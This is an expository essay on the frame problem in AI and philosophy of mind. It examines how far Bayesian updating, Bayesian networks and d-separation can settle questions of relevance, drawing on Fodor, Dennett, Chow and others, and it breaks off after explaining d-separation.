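# The frame problem and Bayesian updating: what probabilistic inference can and cannot settle about relevance

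## The frame problem, and what Bayes' rule needs before it can start

The frame problem arose in artificial intelligence research in 1969, and philosophers of mind later widened it. The original problem is how to describe in logic what an action does without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The wider problem is how any reasoner with a lot of knowledge and little time can find the few things it knows that are relevant to its task without going through all the rest. Both go by the same name in the literature, which has caused a good deal of disagreement. To avoid confusion, we can call the narrow one the logical frame problem and the wide one the relevance problem.

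Bayesian updating is a method for revising beliefs. The reasoner gives each belief a probability and, when evidence comes in, uses a formula called Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability. If probability theory determines how much any piece of evidence should change any belief, it may also determine which evidence is relevant. Critics reply that the rule can be applied only after someone has decided which possibilities to consider and which facts to treat as evidence, and that making those decisions is the same relevance problem.

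### Painting, moving and what stays put

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, ran into the problem while trying to write common sense down in formal logic. They wanted a program to plan by proving that a sequence of actions would reach a goal. Their formalism, the situation calculus, treats the world as a series of snapshots, with each action leading from one snapshot to the next. Murray Shanahan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, shows what goes wrong with just two rules, which logicians call effect axioms:

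- After someone paints object x with colour c, x has colour c.
- After someone moves object x to place p, x is at p.

Suppose a red object is in the house. Someone paints it blue and then carries it to the garden. Obviously it ends up blue and in the garden, but from the rules for painting and moving we can deduce only that it is in the garden. The painting rule implies that the object is blue immediately after it is painted, but neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changes its colour. A deduction has to hold in every case the premises allow, including absurd ones, such as a world where objects turn green when they go outdoors.

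The obvious repair is to state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position. These statements are called frame axioms, and with them the right conclusion follows. But a realistic domain needs a great many of them. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so with M actions and N properties the designer has to write almost MN frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms, practically all of them as trivial as "opening the door does not change the colour of the tea-pot".

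Frame axioms are also not always true. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, illustrates this with a toy world of stacked blocks. Lifting block B off block A normally leaves the top of block C clear, but the frame axiom for this is false if lifting B causes block D to land on C.

People seem to rely on the rule of thumb that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is some reason to think otherwise. This is the common sense law of inertia, and one can view the logical frame problem as the task of stating it formally. Classical logic cannot do this because it is monotonic, which means that an extra premise never removes a conclusion. The law of inertia has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, we would normally conclude that moving an object does not change its colour, but we have to withdraw that conclusion if we learn that the object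 was moved into a pot of paint.

So logicians built non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel old conclusions. Raymond Reiter's version, from 1980, replaces the frame axioms with one default rule: if a fact holds before an action, we conclude that it still holds afterwards, unless that would contradict the rest of what we know. Lifschitz illustrates the rule in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* with people in a room. Alice is inside, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob walks in. An effect axiom puts Bob in the room. The default keeps Alice there, since nothing contradicts her staying, and a mirror-image default keeps Carol outside. Neither default applies to Bob, because assuming that he is still outside would contradict the effect axiom.

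This looked promising until 1987, when Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published the Yale shooting problem. In it, Fred is alive when somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at him. McCarthy had proposed a close relative of Reiter's rule, which was to prefer the story with the fewest departures from normal persistence. Two stories tie on that criterion, one in which the gun stays loaded and Fred dies, and one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred lives. Each contains one departure, so the logic gives no reason to choose the first story, as everybody does.

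For a time the result cast doubt on the entire default approach, though according to Lifschitz it should not have. When Hanks and McDermott restated their counterexample in Reiter's logic, they translated McCarthy's idea and never tested Reiter's own frame default. Researchers then discovered that the programming language Prolog already worked much as Reiter's defaults do, so a six-line program can report that Bob and Alice are both in the room. Later software could do more, and the frame default became a basis for important applications.

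Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". Several formalisms now handle it well enough for logic-based AI, even with complications such as simultaneous actions and continuous change. Gryz is not convinced. He asks where the thinking machines are, if the problem that had prevented anyone from building them is solved. That seems to me to ask too much of a solution to a problem about notation, because a neat way to write down that carrying an object doesn't change its color would not be enough to produce a thinking machine.

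Gryz has a better argument, though. Suppose Hermann speaks Pennsylvania Dutch, and therefore German. Speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch tend to be born in Pennsylvania, while speakers of German tend not to be born in the United States. Default logic supports both conclusions about Hermann's birthplace equally. A human reader can see that his German is irrelevant, since he only speaks it because he speaks Pennsylvania Dutch. The system needs to pick out the relevant fact to get the right answer, but the default rules do not identify it.

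### From non-effects to relevance

Philosophers had been asking about this problem for years. In 1978, Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs about the world could keep them roughly accurate as it acted. In 1983, Jerry Fodor posed the problem for a robot's designer, asking how the program determines which beliefs the robot should re-evaluate, given what it has just done. Neither question is stated in terms of logic or limited to what an action leaves unchanged.

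Shanahan's example is a robot that has to make tea. It keeps its knowledge as a long list of sentences giving the location of each cup, the temperature of the room, the position of its own arms, today's date, the colour of the tea-pot and so on. When it takes a cup out of the cupboard, it needs to revise the sentence about the cup's location but not the ones about the temperature and the tea-pot. But if a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and the sentence about its location is out of date although the robot did nothing to the spoon.

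A robot with a short list of sentences can check them all after every movement, but one with anything like a person's knowledge would have to go through an enormous database each time it turned a motor. Most AI programs of the period followed what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, changing the sentences about things the action is known to affect and leaving the rest alone. This takes little computation, but it misses the spoon. To be sure of catching it, the robot would have to know that it had finished revising, and Fodor compared this to Hamlet's problem of "when to stop thinking".

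Which facts the robot should consider depends on its task. If it is making tea, removing the cup from the cupboard matters because the robot can now fill the cup. If it is cleaning the cupboard, removing the cup matters because this uncovers a patch of shelf. The action and the facts are the same in both cases, so no label of "relevant" attached to a sentence in advance would work for both tasks.

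Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, made the same point with three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it, and the battery and the bomb are on the same wagon. The first robot pulls out the wagon without realising that the bomb is coming along, although it knows where the bomb is. The second deduces the consequences of its plans before acting, and the bomb goes off when it has just proved that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and it runs out of time outside the door, still adding to its list of things to ignore. The third failure is the most instructive because it shows that a relevance test saves no work if the robot must apply it to each item in turn, since that means going through all the items.

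In 1987, the philosopher Clark Glymour stated the frame problem in one sentence. Given an enormous amount of stuff, and a task that calls for some of it, he asked, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?" Icard and Goodman (2015) take this question as their starting point in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*. Glymour's version leaves out the robots, the actions and the logic, so it applies equally to a detective or to a doctor with a puzzling patient. In *Android Epistemology for Babies*, Glymour (2000) later suggested that the principles by which children learn causes and effects might supply a solution over the course of development, which is one reason the problem interested researchers in causal and probabilistic reasoning.

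McDermott and Hayes objected to the expansion, protesting that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original problem (Lormand 1998, *Frame Problem*). Hayes wrote that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". They had a point about the terminology, but Lormand also observes that anyone who hopes to explain human thought as computation has to meet the philosophers' challenge somehow, whatever it is called.

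Dennett argued that the relevance problem is not just the old problem of induction, that is, of what to expect given past experience. If it were, a good theory of probability would go a long way towards solving it, so his argument is the one that a Bayesian most needs to answer. Suppose the second robot has perfect knowledge of all the probabilities. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.5 that the door opens inwards, with probability 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find the belief about the bomb, among all the others, before the bomb explodes.

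### One update, worked through

To judge that argument one needs to see exactly what the Bayesian method does. Write H for a hypothesis and E for a piece of evidence. P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence is taken into account. P(E|H), which one reads as "the probability of E given H", is the likelihood: how probable the evidence would be if H were true. Bayes' rule combines these into the posterior, P(H|E), the probability of H in the light of the evidence:

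P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not-H) × P(not-H)]

The bottom line is simply the total probability of seeing E, whether or not H is true.

Suppose a driver turns the key and the car will not start. She wonders whether the battery is flat, and since it is fairly new she gives that a probability of 0.10. She switches on the headlights and they are dim. If the battery is flat, dim lights have a probability of 0.9. If the trouble lies elsewhere, they have a probability of only 0.05. So:

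P(flat | dim) = (0.9 × 0.10) / (0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

Of a thousand drivers in her position, 100 would have flat batteries, and 90 of those would see dim lights. The other 900 would have a different fault, and 45 of them would also see dim lights. So two thirds of the 135 drivers with dim lights would have flat batteries. If her lights had been bright, the same arithmetic would have given a probability of a flat battery of about 0.01.

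Bayes' rule is an undisputed theorem. It relates probabilities that the driver holds at a single time, so she could have worked out the 0.67 the day before, while the car was running well. Seeing the lights calls for a further principle, conditionalization, under which her new probability for H, on learning E, should be her old P(H|E). "Bayesian updating" normally means following this principle. Her hypothesis space is the set of possibilities over which she spreads her probability, here "flat" and "not flat".

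### What the driver had to bring

The calculation took one line. Everything that went into it came from somewhere else.

She based the prior of 0.10 on what she knew about the battery. With a prior of 0.30, the same dim lights would have given about 0.89. Bayes' rule does not determine which prior is sensible. The prior should reflect everything she knows, which is demanding. She may have left the radio on overnight. If she remembers that, 0.10 is far too low. If she knows it but it does not come to mind, she will apply the rule correctly and still get an answer she would reject once she remembered, because nothing in the formula retrieves relevant memories.

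The hypothesis "not flat" covers an empty tank, a failed starter motor, a corroded battery terminal and any number of other faults. Its likelihood of 0.05 is an average over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose that corroded terminals have a prior of 0.045 and always dim the lights, and that none of the other faults ever does. This gives the 0.05 in the example (0.045 divided by 0.90), and seeing dim lights raises the probability of corroded terminals to one third. A driver who has never heard of corroded terminals will see hardly any way for the lights to be dim unless the battery is flat. She might put the likelihood at 0.001 instead, which makes her posterior for a flat battery 0.99. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is nearly certain because she hasn't considered corroded terminals.

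She also had to choose which evidence to use. She looked at the headlights, but she could have looked at the fuel gauge, the weather or the odometer. Then she had to describe what she saw. "The lights are dim" and "the left light is dim" might both be true of the same car, but the first points to the battery and the second to a bulb. Sunlight can make good headlights look dim, so if it was noon, 0.05 was too low for the second likelihood. Raising it to 0.3 lowers the posterior to 0.25.

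Bayes' rule is no more defective for needing these inputs than deductive logic is for needing premises. But the need matters if someone offers updating as a solution to the relevance problem, because the driver had to supply several of the things that the tea-making robot could not find. A Bayesian can reply that the model should contain everything from the start, including the radio, the terminals, the time of day and all the probabilities that connect them, and that the calculation will then show what matters. Whether this reply works depends on three questions, and a reasoner can do well on one and still fail on another.

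Bayes' rule can raise the probability of a possibility only if that possibility is already in the hypothesis space. A puzzle that McCarthy used, and Dennett retells, bears on this. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone hears the puzzle and proposes walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which was neither mentioned nor ruled out. McCarthy doubted that probability could help, because the imaginary situation itself has no probability, which makes it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that situation. I think this is too quick, because a Bayesian can assign a degree of belief to anything a person can consider. But the person has to think of the bridge before assigning it a probability.

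A reasoner can fail to find relevant knowledge that it already has. Dennett's robot includes the bomb in its hypothesis space and assigns it the correct probability, but still gets blown up. The driver who forgets the radio is a milder case of the same failure.

The reasoner may also be unable to compute the update in the time it has. Icard and Goodman assume that a person's causal knowledge forms one very large Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and they expect calculations over the whole network to be intractable. The natural response is to pick out the relevant part first and then calculate. Nobandegani and Psaromiligkos (2017) object in *The Causal Frame Problem* that the relevant part may be enormous, or even infinite, so a reasoner who insisted on collecting all of it would never start the calculation.

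## Fodor's argument that anything may be relevant to anything

A reasoner cannot collect all its relevant knowledge before calculating if there is too much of it. Fodor thought the problem was worse, because any belief may turn out to bear on any other, so nobody can mark off the relevant ones in advance. He concluded that thinking is not ordinary computation. Since he also considered the computational theory of mind the only plausible one, he expected psychology to explain very little about thinking. Updating by Bayes' rule is a computation too, so his argument threatens the idea that people think by updating probabilities.

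### The argument in steps

Fodor believed that computation could explain part of the mind. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, gives the example of a trusted friend who jabs a finger towards your eye. You blink even if you are sure he would never hurt you, because the blink reflex has no access to that belief. Perception is similar. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, and the lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor called such systems informationally encapsulated, meaning that each can use only its own small store of information. Because such a system has so little to search, the relevance problem does not arise for it.

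Fodor called deciding what to believe "belief fixation." He modelled it on the way scientists confirm hypotheses, which he thought had two troublesome properties.

Fodor calls confirmation isotropic because the facts that support or undermine a hypothesis can come from anywhere in what we know. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy", if only we could think of ways to connect them. Chow (2013) gives an everyday example in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*. Tonight's football result, which seems unrelated to whether there is beer in your friend's fridge, becomes relevant if you believe that his favourite team was playing and that he drinks too much whenever it wins.

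Confirmation is also Quinean, meaning that the support for a hypothesis depends on features of the entire belief system. The term comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that evidence tests our beliefs as a whole. Fodor imagined two astrophysical theories that make the same predictions for every test anyone can think of. One may still have stronger support because it is simpler or fits better with our other beliefs.

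The argument that Fodor developed in his books and papers of 1983, 1987 and 2000 goes roughly like this:

1. People fix beliefs in much the same way as scientists confirm hypotheses.
2. Scientific confirmation is isotropic: any belief may bear on any other.
3. Scientific confirmation is Quinean: support depends on features of the whole belief system, such as its simplicity.
4. So belief fixation depends on the whole belief system.
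5. A computation depends only on local properties of the representations it works on, such as which symbols they contain and in what order.
6. So computation cannot explain belief fixation.

Step 5 can support the conclusion in two ways, which readers often confuse. The first is that symbols are the wrong sort of thing to carry a property like simplicity, however fast the computer is. The second is that a computer could take account of the whole belief system only by going through all of it, which would take far too long. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, distinguish the two and argue that the objection about symbols fails.

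### Local symbols and global results

Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This thought complicates a plan to sail to Chicago but not a plan to drive there, although the same symbols express it in both cases. Fodor argued that if those symbols determined how simple the thought was, adding it would complicate every plan by the same amount, which it obviously doesn't.

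Ludwig and Schneider reply that the same contribution can have different results depending on what it is added to. Adding a gram of matter to the Moon hardly changes the Moon's size, but adding a gram to a star on the brink of collapse may change the star's size enormously. Fodor himself had a similar example. Adding the sentence "John loves Mary" to a text always contributes three words, but whether the new total is odd or even depends on how many words the text already had.

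Fodor denied that simplicity works like this, arguing that a thought adds more complexity to some theories than to others. Ludwig and Schneider answer with a toy geometrical example in which a figure is simpler the fewer sides it has. Filling the notch in an L-shaped figure with a square tile reduces the number of sides from six to four. Attaching the same tile so that it juts out from a figure increases the number of sides, even though the tile itself still has four.

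The driver with the dim headlights is a Bayesian example. Dim lights made her much more confident that the battery was flat, but only because they were improbable under the other faults. If the other faults had made dim lights just as probable as a flat battery did, the same likelihood of 0.9 would not have changed her confidence. Every step is simple arithmetic, but the answer depends on all the rival hypotheses. So a computation can be sensitive to a whole set of beliefs even though each number in it is the same whichever set it belongs to.

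None of this proves that the mind is a computer. Ludwig and Schneider think whether representations have suitable local properties in every case is an empirical question. They are optimistic because the rest of science has not needed basic laws about relational properties. For instance, Kepler's laws are about planets, but deeper laws explain them without referring to planets.

The problem of search remains. The thought that it is cold may remind someone of Beethoven's Ninth because she first heard the symphony on a cold day, and a machine that had to check every item in its memory to find such connections would be hopelessly slow. Ludwig and Schneider regard this as a puzzle that further research may solve, whereas the argument about symbols, if it had worked, would have ruled out a solution. In *Yes, it does* (2007), Schneider had already called relevance a serious research issue but no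 reason to expect cognitive science to fail. They are right about the logic, because the fact that any belief *may* matter does not imply that a reasoner has to inspect every belief. Whether it has to also depends on how the beliefs are organised.

### Six problems under one name

Chow distinguishes six "guises" of the frame problem. The first in the table is the logical frame problem, and the other five are versions of the relevance problem. The last column shows how each affects a reasoner who uses Bayes' rule.

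| Chow's name | The problem | For a Bayesian reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| AI Frame Problem | How to state briefly that an action leaves most properties unchanged | Arises in writing the model, before any updating |
| Update Problem | Which beliefs to revise when new information arrives | Conditionalization gives the answer in principle, but someone has to compute it |
| Generalized Relevance Problem | What is relevant to a task, out of everything that could bear on it | Arises in full |
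| Computational Relevance Problem | How to limit what one considers at an affordable cost | Arises in full, since Bayes' rule sets no limit |
| Epistemological Relevance Problem | How to consider mostly what is relevant, or know what is relevant | The probabilities answer it if the model is right, but the model has to come from somewhere |
| Representational Relevance Problem | How to organise knowledge so that the right information is available at the right time | Arises in full, since one can store probabilities well or badly |

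Many proposed solutions address the computational problem but not the epistemological one. Limiting what one considers is easy. Chow points out that a person could make every decision by consulting only the top three items on a grocery list. This would be very quick, but it would be useless for decisions that were not about groceries.

The sleeping dog strategy, which is to revise only what an action is known to affect, is a more sensible way to limit the work. Fodor complained that it is "empty" until someone has decided what counts as a fact for the purposes at hand. To say that an action changes one situation into another, we must already have decided which features make up a situation, and that is a decision about relevance. Chow thinks Fodor gave up too early, because a few simple cues may be enough to identify a familiar kind of situation, even if they sometimes mislead. But he agrees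 that the strategy is incomplete. When a program that uses it works well, its programmers have already worked out which facts go with which actions, and the strategy does not explain how.

An obvious probabilistic version leaves every probability unchanged unless the model links it to the new evidence. It takes little computation, but it fails to account for the spoon in the tea-cup for the same reason the original did.

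Search engines show that a system can have an enormous store of information and still be fast, and the philosopher Richard Samuels suggested that the mind might use similar techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone searching for "banana" and "mandolin". The engine finds every page that mentions both, out of several billion, in a fraction of a second because it uses an index instead of reading the pages one by one. But the user had to supply the words, so the search doesn't explain how a reasoner works out that bananas and mandolins are what it should look up.

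The task could supply the words to look up, but a robot moving a cup will find the spoon under "cup" only if somebody has filed it there. Chow makes the same point with a large bookcase in which someone is looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. If the books are ordered by author, she can go straight to Doyle. If they are ordered by genre, she has to find the mysteries first, and if they are in no order, no search method will do well except by luck. If she wants to know about Holmes's methods in general, some of the useful books may be biographies of Doyle or studies of real detectives, on other shelves.

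Chow therefore treats the representational problem as central. Quick rules of thumb bring up useful information because human knowledge is already well organised. He suggests that this knowledge may be a network of linked mental files, with activity spreading from one to the next, but he calls this a gesture towards a solution. A Bayesian account must also explain how knowledge is organised, because a list of correct probabilities in no particular order would be like the unsorted bookcase.

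### Contexts within contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, came to a similar worry by a very different route. McClamrock remarks in *Holism Without Tears* that Dreyfus and Fodor agreed about little else. Dreyfus started by observing that relevance depends on context. The facts relevant to a robot making tea, for example, differ from those relevant when it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer might therefore write a list of relevant facts for each context and have the robot look up the right list.

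But the robot then has to recognise which context it is in. Suppose it sees a boiling kettle and an open packet of tea, and concludes that it is making tea. Those clues are good in a kitchen but much worse in a shop where someone is demonstrating kettles. To tell that it is in a shop, the robot would have to notice the price tags and ignore the wallpaper, and price tags indicate a shop only in some wider context, since a kitchen may contain a new kettle with its tag still on. The robot can recognise each context only by its relevant features, and which features are relevant depends on a broader context. As Dreyfus put it, the AI worker faces "a regress of contexts".

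McDermott answered that people don't get to the end of the regress either. Novice chess players overlook the consequences of their moves even though they have all the information needed to work them out. A machine may therefore stop early and sometimes be wrong, as people are. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfection, but it doesn't explain why people so often stop in the right place. A robot that stops after examining the wallpaper is just as quick as one that stops after examining the price tags, and the fact that people make mistakes is no reason to examine the tags instead.

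Fodor also described a regress. If the mind uses rules of thumb, it has to decide which rule to use, then how to decide that, and so on. Chow replies that some rules may be built into the mind, so that a cue triggers them without any decision. That would stop Dreyfus's regress too, at a point where the robot simply reacts to price tags. We would then have to explain how the built-in reactions came to suit the world, perhaps through evolution and learning. Dreyfus thought that skilled people cope without consulting rules about contexts at all.

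Bayesian inference offers another way out by treating the context as one more unknown. The robot assigns some probability to being in a kitchen and some to being in a shop, and calculates how probable the kettle, the packet and the price tags would be in each. The same calculation identifies the context and interprets the clues, so the robot does not have to identify the context first. This deals with the circularity, but the calculation covers only the contexts and clues already in the model. If nobody has included shops, the price tags cannot raise the probability of being in one. Dreyfus's wider complaint was that AI had succeeded only where the possibly relevant facts were fixed in advance, as in chess, whereas people cope with an open-ended range of situations. The same complaint applies to a probabilistic model with a fixed list of contexts.

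### Do people have to meet Fodor's standard?

Several critics think the puzzle exists only because Fodor asked too much of people. In a commentary published with Fodor's *Precis*, Glymour could not tell what Fodor meant by saying that botany *can* bear on astronomy. The claim is plainly false if it means that astronomers consider all of botany before accepting a theory, since astrophysicists never cite botanical facts "except out of whimsy". Scientists do notice when distant subjects conflict, as astrophysics and evolution might, and then revise their theories, but most of the time they keep the subjects apart.

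Glymour also argues that local checks can protect the consistency of a whole body of knowledge. Psychoanalysis will not contradict physics, since the two use different vocabularies. A theory of fundamental particles could in principle conflict with organic chemistry, but only by way of quantum theory, so checking the particle theory against quantum theory is enough. This is the best reply to the step from "anything may matter" to "everything needs checking", though Glymour admits he has no idea how people learn to divide up their knowledge in this way, or how to make an android do it.

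Some evidence suggests that animals neglect relevant information even when it is available to them. In another commentary on the same paper, C. R. Gallistel and Ken Cheng describe an experiment in which rats saw food at one spot in a rectangular box. The experimenters took the rats out and, 75 seconds later, put them in an identical box with the food buried. A rectangle looks the same after a half-turn, so its shape leaves two possible spots, but the walls and corners differed in colour, texture and smell, which was enough to identify the right one. The rats dug about equally often at the right spot and at its mirror position across the centre. When the food was in the same corner every time, they learned to use the other cues but still made many mistakes. Gallistel and Cheng knew of no compelling evidence that people have a similar system, so the experiment weakens Fodor's picture of thought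 without refuting it.

Fuller and Samuels (2014) also criticize the comparison with science. In *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, they argue that there are importantly different types of theory about scientific inference, and that Fodor mixed up several distinct claims about holism. A theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis differs from a theory of what goes on in a scientist's head, because support could depend on everything we know even if no scientist ever thinks about more than a small part of it.

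Pinker adds in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor credited the individual mind with what the scientific community took millennia to achieve. Common sense accomplishes much less, so a computational theory may have less to explain.

Chow defended the comparison in *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016), concluding that everyday thought is like scientific inference, but not precisely in the way Fodor claimed. One difference, noted in his earlier paper, is that scientists work in teams for years to find out what is relevant to what, and still miss things, while people making a sandwich settle for whatever they happen to remember. In Chow's view, only a review of everything one believes could guarantee that nothing relevant had been missed. People do not attempt this, but he allows that it might still be an ideal worth moving towards.

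Fodor required the mind to use a non-arbitrary sample of the relevant evidence. In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, Dietrich and Fields (1995) argue that no computer could do this, because we can seldom tell what is relevant to a hypothesis until afterwards. They add that no other physical system could do it either. If they are right, people do not fix beliefs in the way Fodor described, since brains are physical systems, and there is no such ability for computation to explain. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a University of Maryland dissertation, likewise traces Fodor's pessimism to a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

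That still leaves people's ordinary success to explain. Fodor's evidence for it was "our not all being dead". Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, try to explain it with a lower standard. Suppose you have invited Granny to dinner and decide on osso bucco because she likes Italian food, raves about a restaurant that specialises in it, and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. Your decision is reasonable even though, after all these years, you have much more evidence about her tastes that you didn't consider, including her remark that one can't find good veal any more.

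For Sperber and Wilson, a mind only needs reasonable expectations of relevance. They define relevance as a balance between the effect of a piece of information on one's beliefs and the effort of processing it. Someone with a lottery ticket gains more from hearing "you have won $500" than from hearing that she has won $10, $500 or $1,000, which tells her less. If the $500 message came as a logical riddle involving the square root of 2207, it would have the same effect once she solved it, but it would take more effort and so be less relevant. The same balance applies to an example of Fodor's, who jokingly calls every particle a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is on. Nobody bothers to infer that every particle is now a fridgeon, because the inference takes effort and nothing further follows from it.

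A mind cannot compare the relevance of everything it knows, so Sperber and Wilson propose that it starts with whatever takes least effort, namely the most noticeable thing around it and whatever it recalls most easily. This would hardly ever work if attention and memory were random, but people notice sudden noises and other people's faces, and seeing a snake reminds them of what they know about snakes. The mind can also decide when to stop thinking without calculating the value of each line of thought. Several usually compete for attention at once, and it can put more effort into those that are producing results and drop those that are not.

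Sperber and Wilson accept that this procedure would abandon some promising thoughts too early. They say an isolated individual has no chance of making a true scientific discovery, and they credit discoveries to communities that share information over long periods. Their proposal drops Fodor's impossible standard and gives a plausible account of when to stop. But it depends heavily on memory bringing up the right things, and they say they have no theory of memory of their own. They therefore leave unexplained how memory does this, which is much the same as Chow's representational problem.

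### What degrees of belief can and cannot do

A Bayesian can accept that any belief may bear on any other, and can say by how much. Suppose that if the team playing tonight is the friend's favourite, the probability that there is beer left in his fridge is 0.2 after a win and 0.8 after a loss. If it is some other team, the probability is 0.5 whatever the result. The team is as likely to win as to lose, so before the match the probability that there will be beer left is 0.5.

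Now you learn that the team won. If you were 90 percent sure that it was his team, the probability of beer falls to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. If you were only 10 percent sure, it falls to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. Ordinary conditional probabilities can therefore express isotropy, since the same news matters a lot or hardly at all depending on what else you believe.

Probabilities can express the Quinean property too, though they do less to explain it. Fodor's two astrophysical theories make the same predictions, so any evidence E has the same likelihood under both. When we divide one posterior by the other, the likelihoods cancel:

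P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂)

The ratio of the two theories' probabilities stays at its prior value however much evidence comes in. If the simpler theory deserves more belief, the reasoner must give it a higher prior probability. Bayes' rule preserves this preference but does not specify where it should come from or how to measure simplicity.

Degrees of relevance also let a reasoner ignore some facts sensibly. The number of titles in the Library of Congress may be remotely relevant to a football match. If learning that number would only change the probability of a win from 0.5 to 0.4999, a person loses practically nothing by never thinking about it. A reasoner who could only class facts as relevant or irrelevant would have to count it as relevant.

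A reasoner can know a fact without knowing its effects. It could store the effects in advance, but the simplest way to do that is to list a probability for every combination of facts, and thirty yes-or-no facts already have more than a billion combinations. Otherwise, it has to calculate each effect when needed, which requires first thinking of the fact. Dennett's robot, for example, had excellent probabilities but did not consult the one about the bomb in time.

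The reasoner also can't solve this by testing facts one at a time and discarding those with small effects. Suppose again that you are only 10 percent sure that tonight's team is your friend's favourite. If you learn that it is, but not who won, the probability of beer stays at 0.5. If you learn only that the team won, it falls to 0.47. You might reasonably dismiss each fact on its own, but together they lower the probability to 0.2. To be sure of catching such cases, a reasoner would have to test facts in combination, and a thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

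## How probability theory defines relevance inside a model

A Bayesian can argue that we don't need to test a thousand facts in every combination, which nobody could do, to see which of them matter. Probability theory defines relevance exactly, and from a well-built model we can see which facts could affect which others before we calculate any probabilities.

Write K for everything the reasoner already knows. Evidence E is relevant to a hypothesis H, given K, when

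P(H|E,K) ≠ P(H|K)

Evidence E is relevant to a hypothesis H, given background knowledge K, if learning E would change the probability of H. If it would not, E is irrelevant to H, and statisticians say that E and H are independent given K. Danks (2014) gives two examples in *Unifying the Mind*. The colour of his shirt is independent of the temperature in Moscow, so hearing that the shirt is blue does not help anyone guess the temperature. Snow in Pittsburgh does help a little, because it means it is probably winter in Moscow too.

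Relevance in this sense is mutual. If dim headlights change the probability of a flat battery, a flat battery also changes the probability of dim headlights. Relevance also depends on K, as with the football result and the beer, so a fact that is irrelevant now can become decisive a minute later if K changes.

### A car with two possible faults

Suppose a car can fail to start for only two reasons, a flat battery and an empty tank. Each has a probability of 0.1, the two are independent, and either one prevents the car from starting. The fuel gauge is accurate. Before the driver turns the key, the gauge gives her no information about the battery, because the probability of a flat battery is 0.1 whatever the gauge reads.

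She turns the key and nothing happens. The car starts only if both the battery and the tank are fine, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the probability of failure was 0.19. A flat battery always makes the car fail, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(battery flat | car fails) = (1 × 0.1) / 0.19 ≈ 0.526

The gauge now matters a great deal. If it shows that there is fuel, the battery must be flat, because nothing else can be wrong. If it reads empty, the probability of a flat battery falls back to 0.1. An empty tank stops the car whether or not the battery is flat, so the failure is no longer evidence about the battery. Statisticians call this explaining away.

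Turning the key changed only her knowledge, not the connection between the gauge and the battery. If she had classed the gauge as relevant to fuel but not to the battery, that classification would have worked until the car failed to start and misled her afterwards.

### What the missing arrows do

A Bayesian network can represent these shifts without a separate entry for each one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes such a network as a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows are causal influences, with conditional probabilities for the strength of each influence. The arrows may not form a loop. In the car example, arrows run from the battery and the tank to the failure, and from the tank to the gauge. If we include the headlights, another arrow runs from the battery to the lights.

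Each variable needs a table of probabilities for its own parents only, which are the variables with arrows pointing directly at it. We can then recover the probability of any complete state of the car by multiplication:

P(battery, tank, failure, gauge, lights) = P(battery) × P(tank) × P(failure | battery, tank) × P(gauge | tank) × P(lights | battery)

This takes ten numbers, whereas a table of every combination of the five variables would take 31. The saving grows quickly as variables are added. For thirty yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each, 240 numbers are enough, instead of more than a billion.

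The saving comes from the missing arrows. Under what Danks calls the Markov assumption, once we know the values of a variable's parents, no other variable helps us predict it, except possibly those further down the arrows. In his example, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes symptoms. If you know only that someone was exposed, you should expect symptoms more than you did before. But infection "screens off" exposure from symptoms: if you already know whether he is infected, learning about the exposure does not help you predict his symptoms.

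A common cause also screens off its effects from one another. Dim headlights make it more likely that the car will fail to start, but a driver who has tested the battery learns nothing more from them about whether the car will start. Observing a common effect makes its independent causes relevant to each other. The battery's charge and the fuel level are independent until the driver learns that the car has failed to start, and then news about one changes the probability of the other.

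These rules combine into a test called d-separation. To find out whether one variable is relevant to another, we trace every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A known variable blocks a path if it is a link in a chain or a common cause. A common effect blocks a path unless we know that effect or anything further down the arrows from it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what we know, whatever numbers are in the tables.

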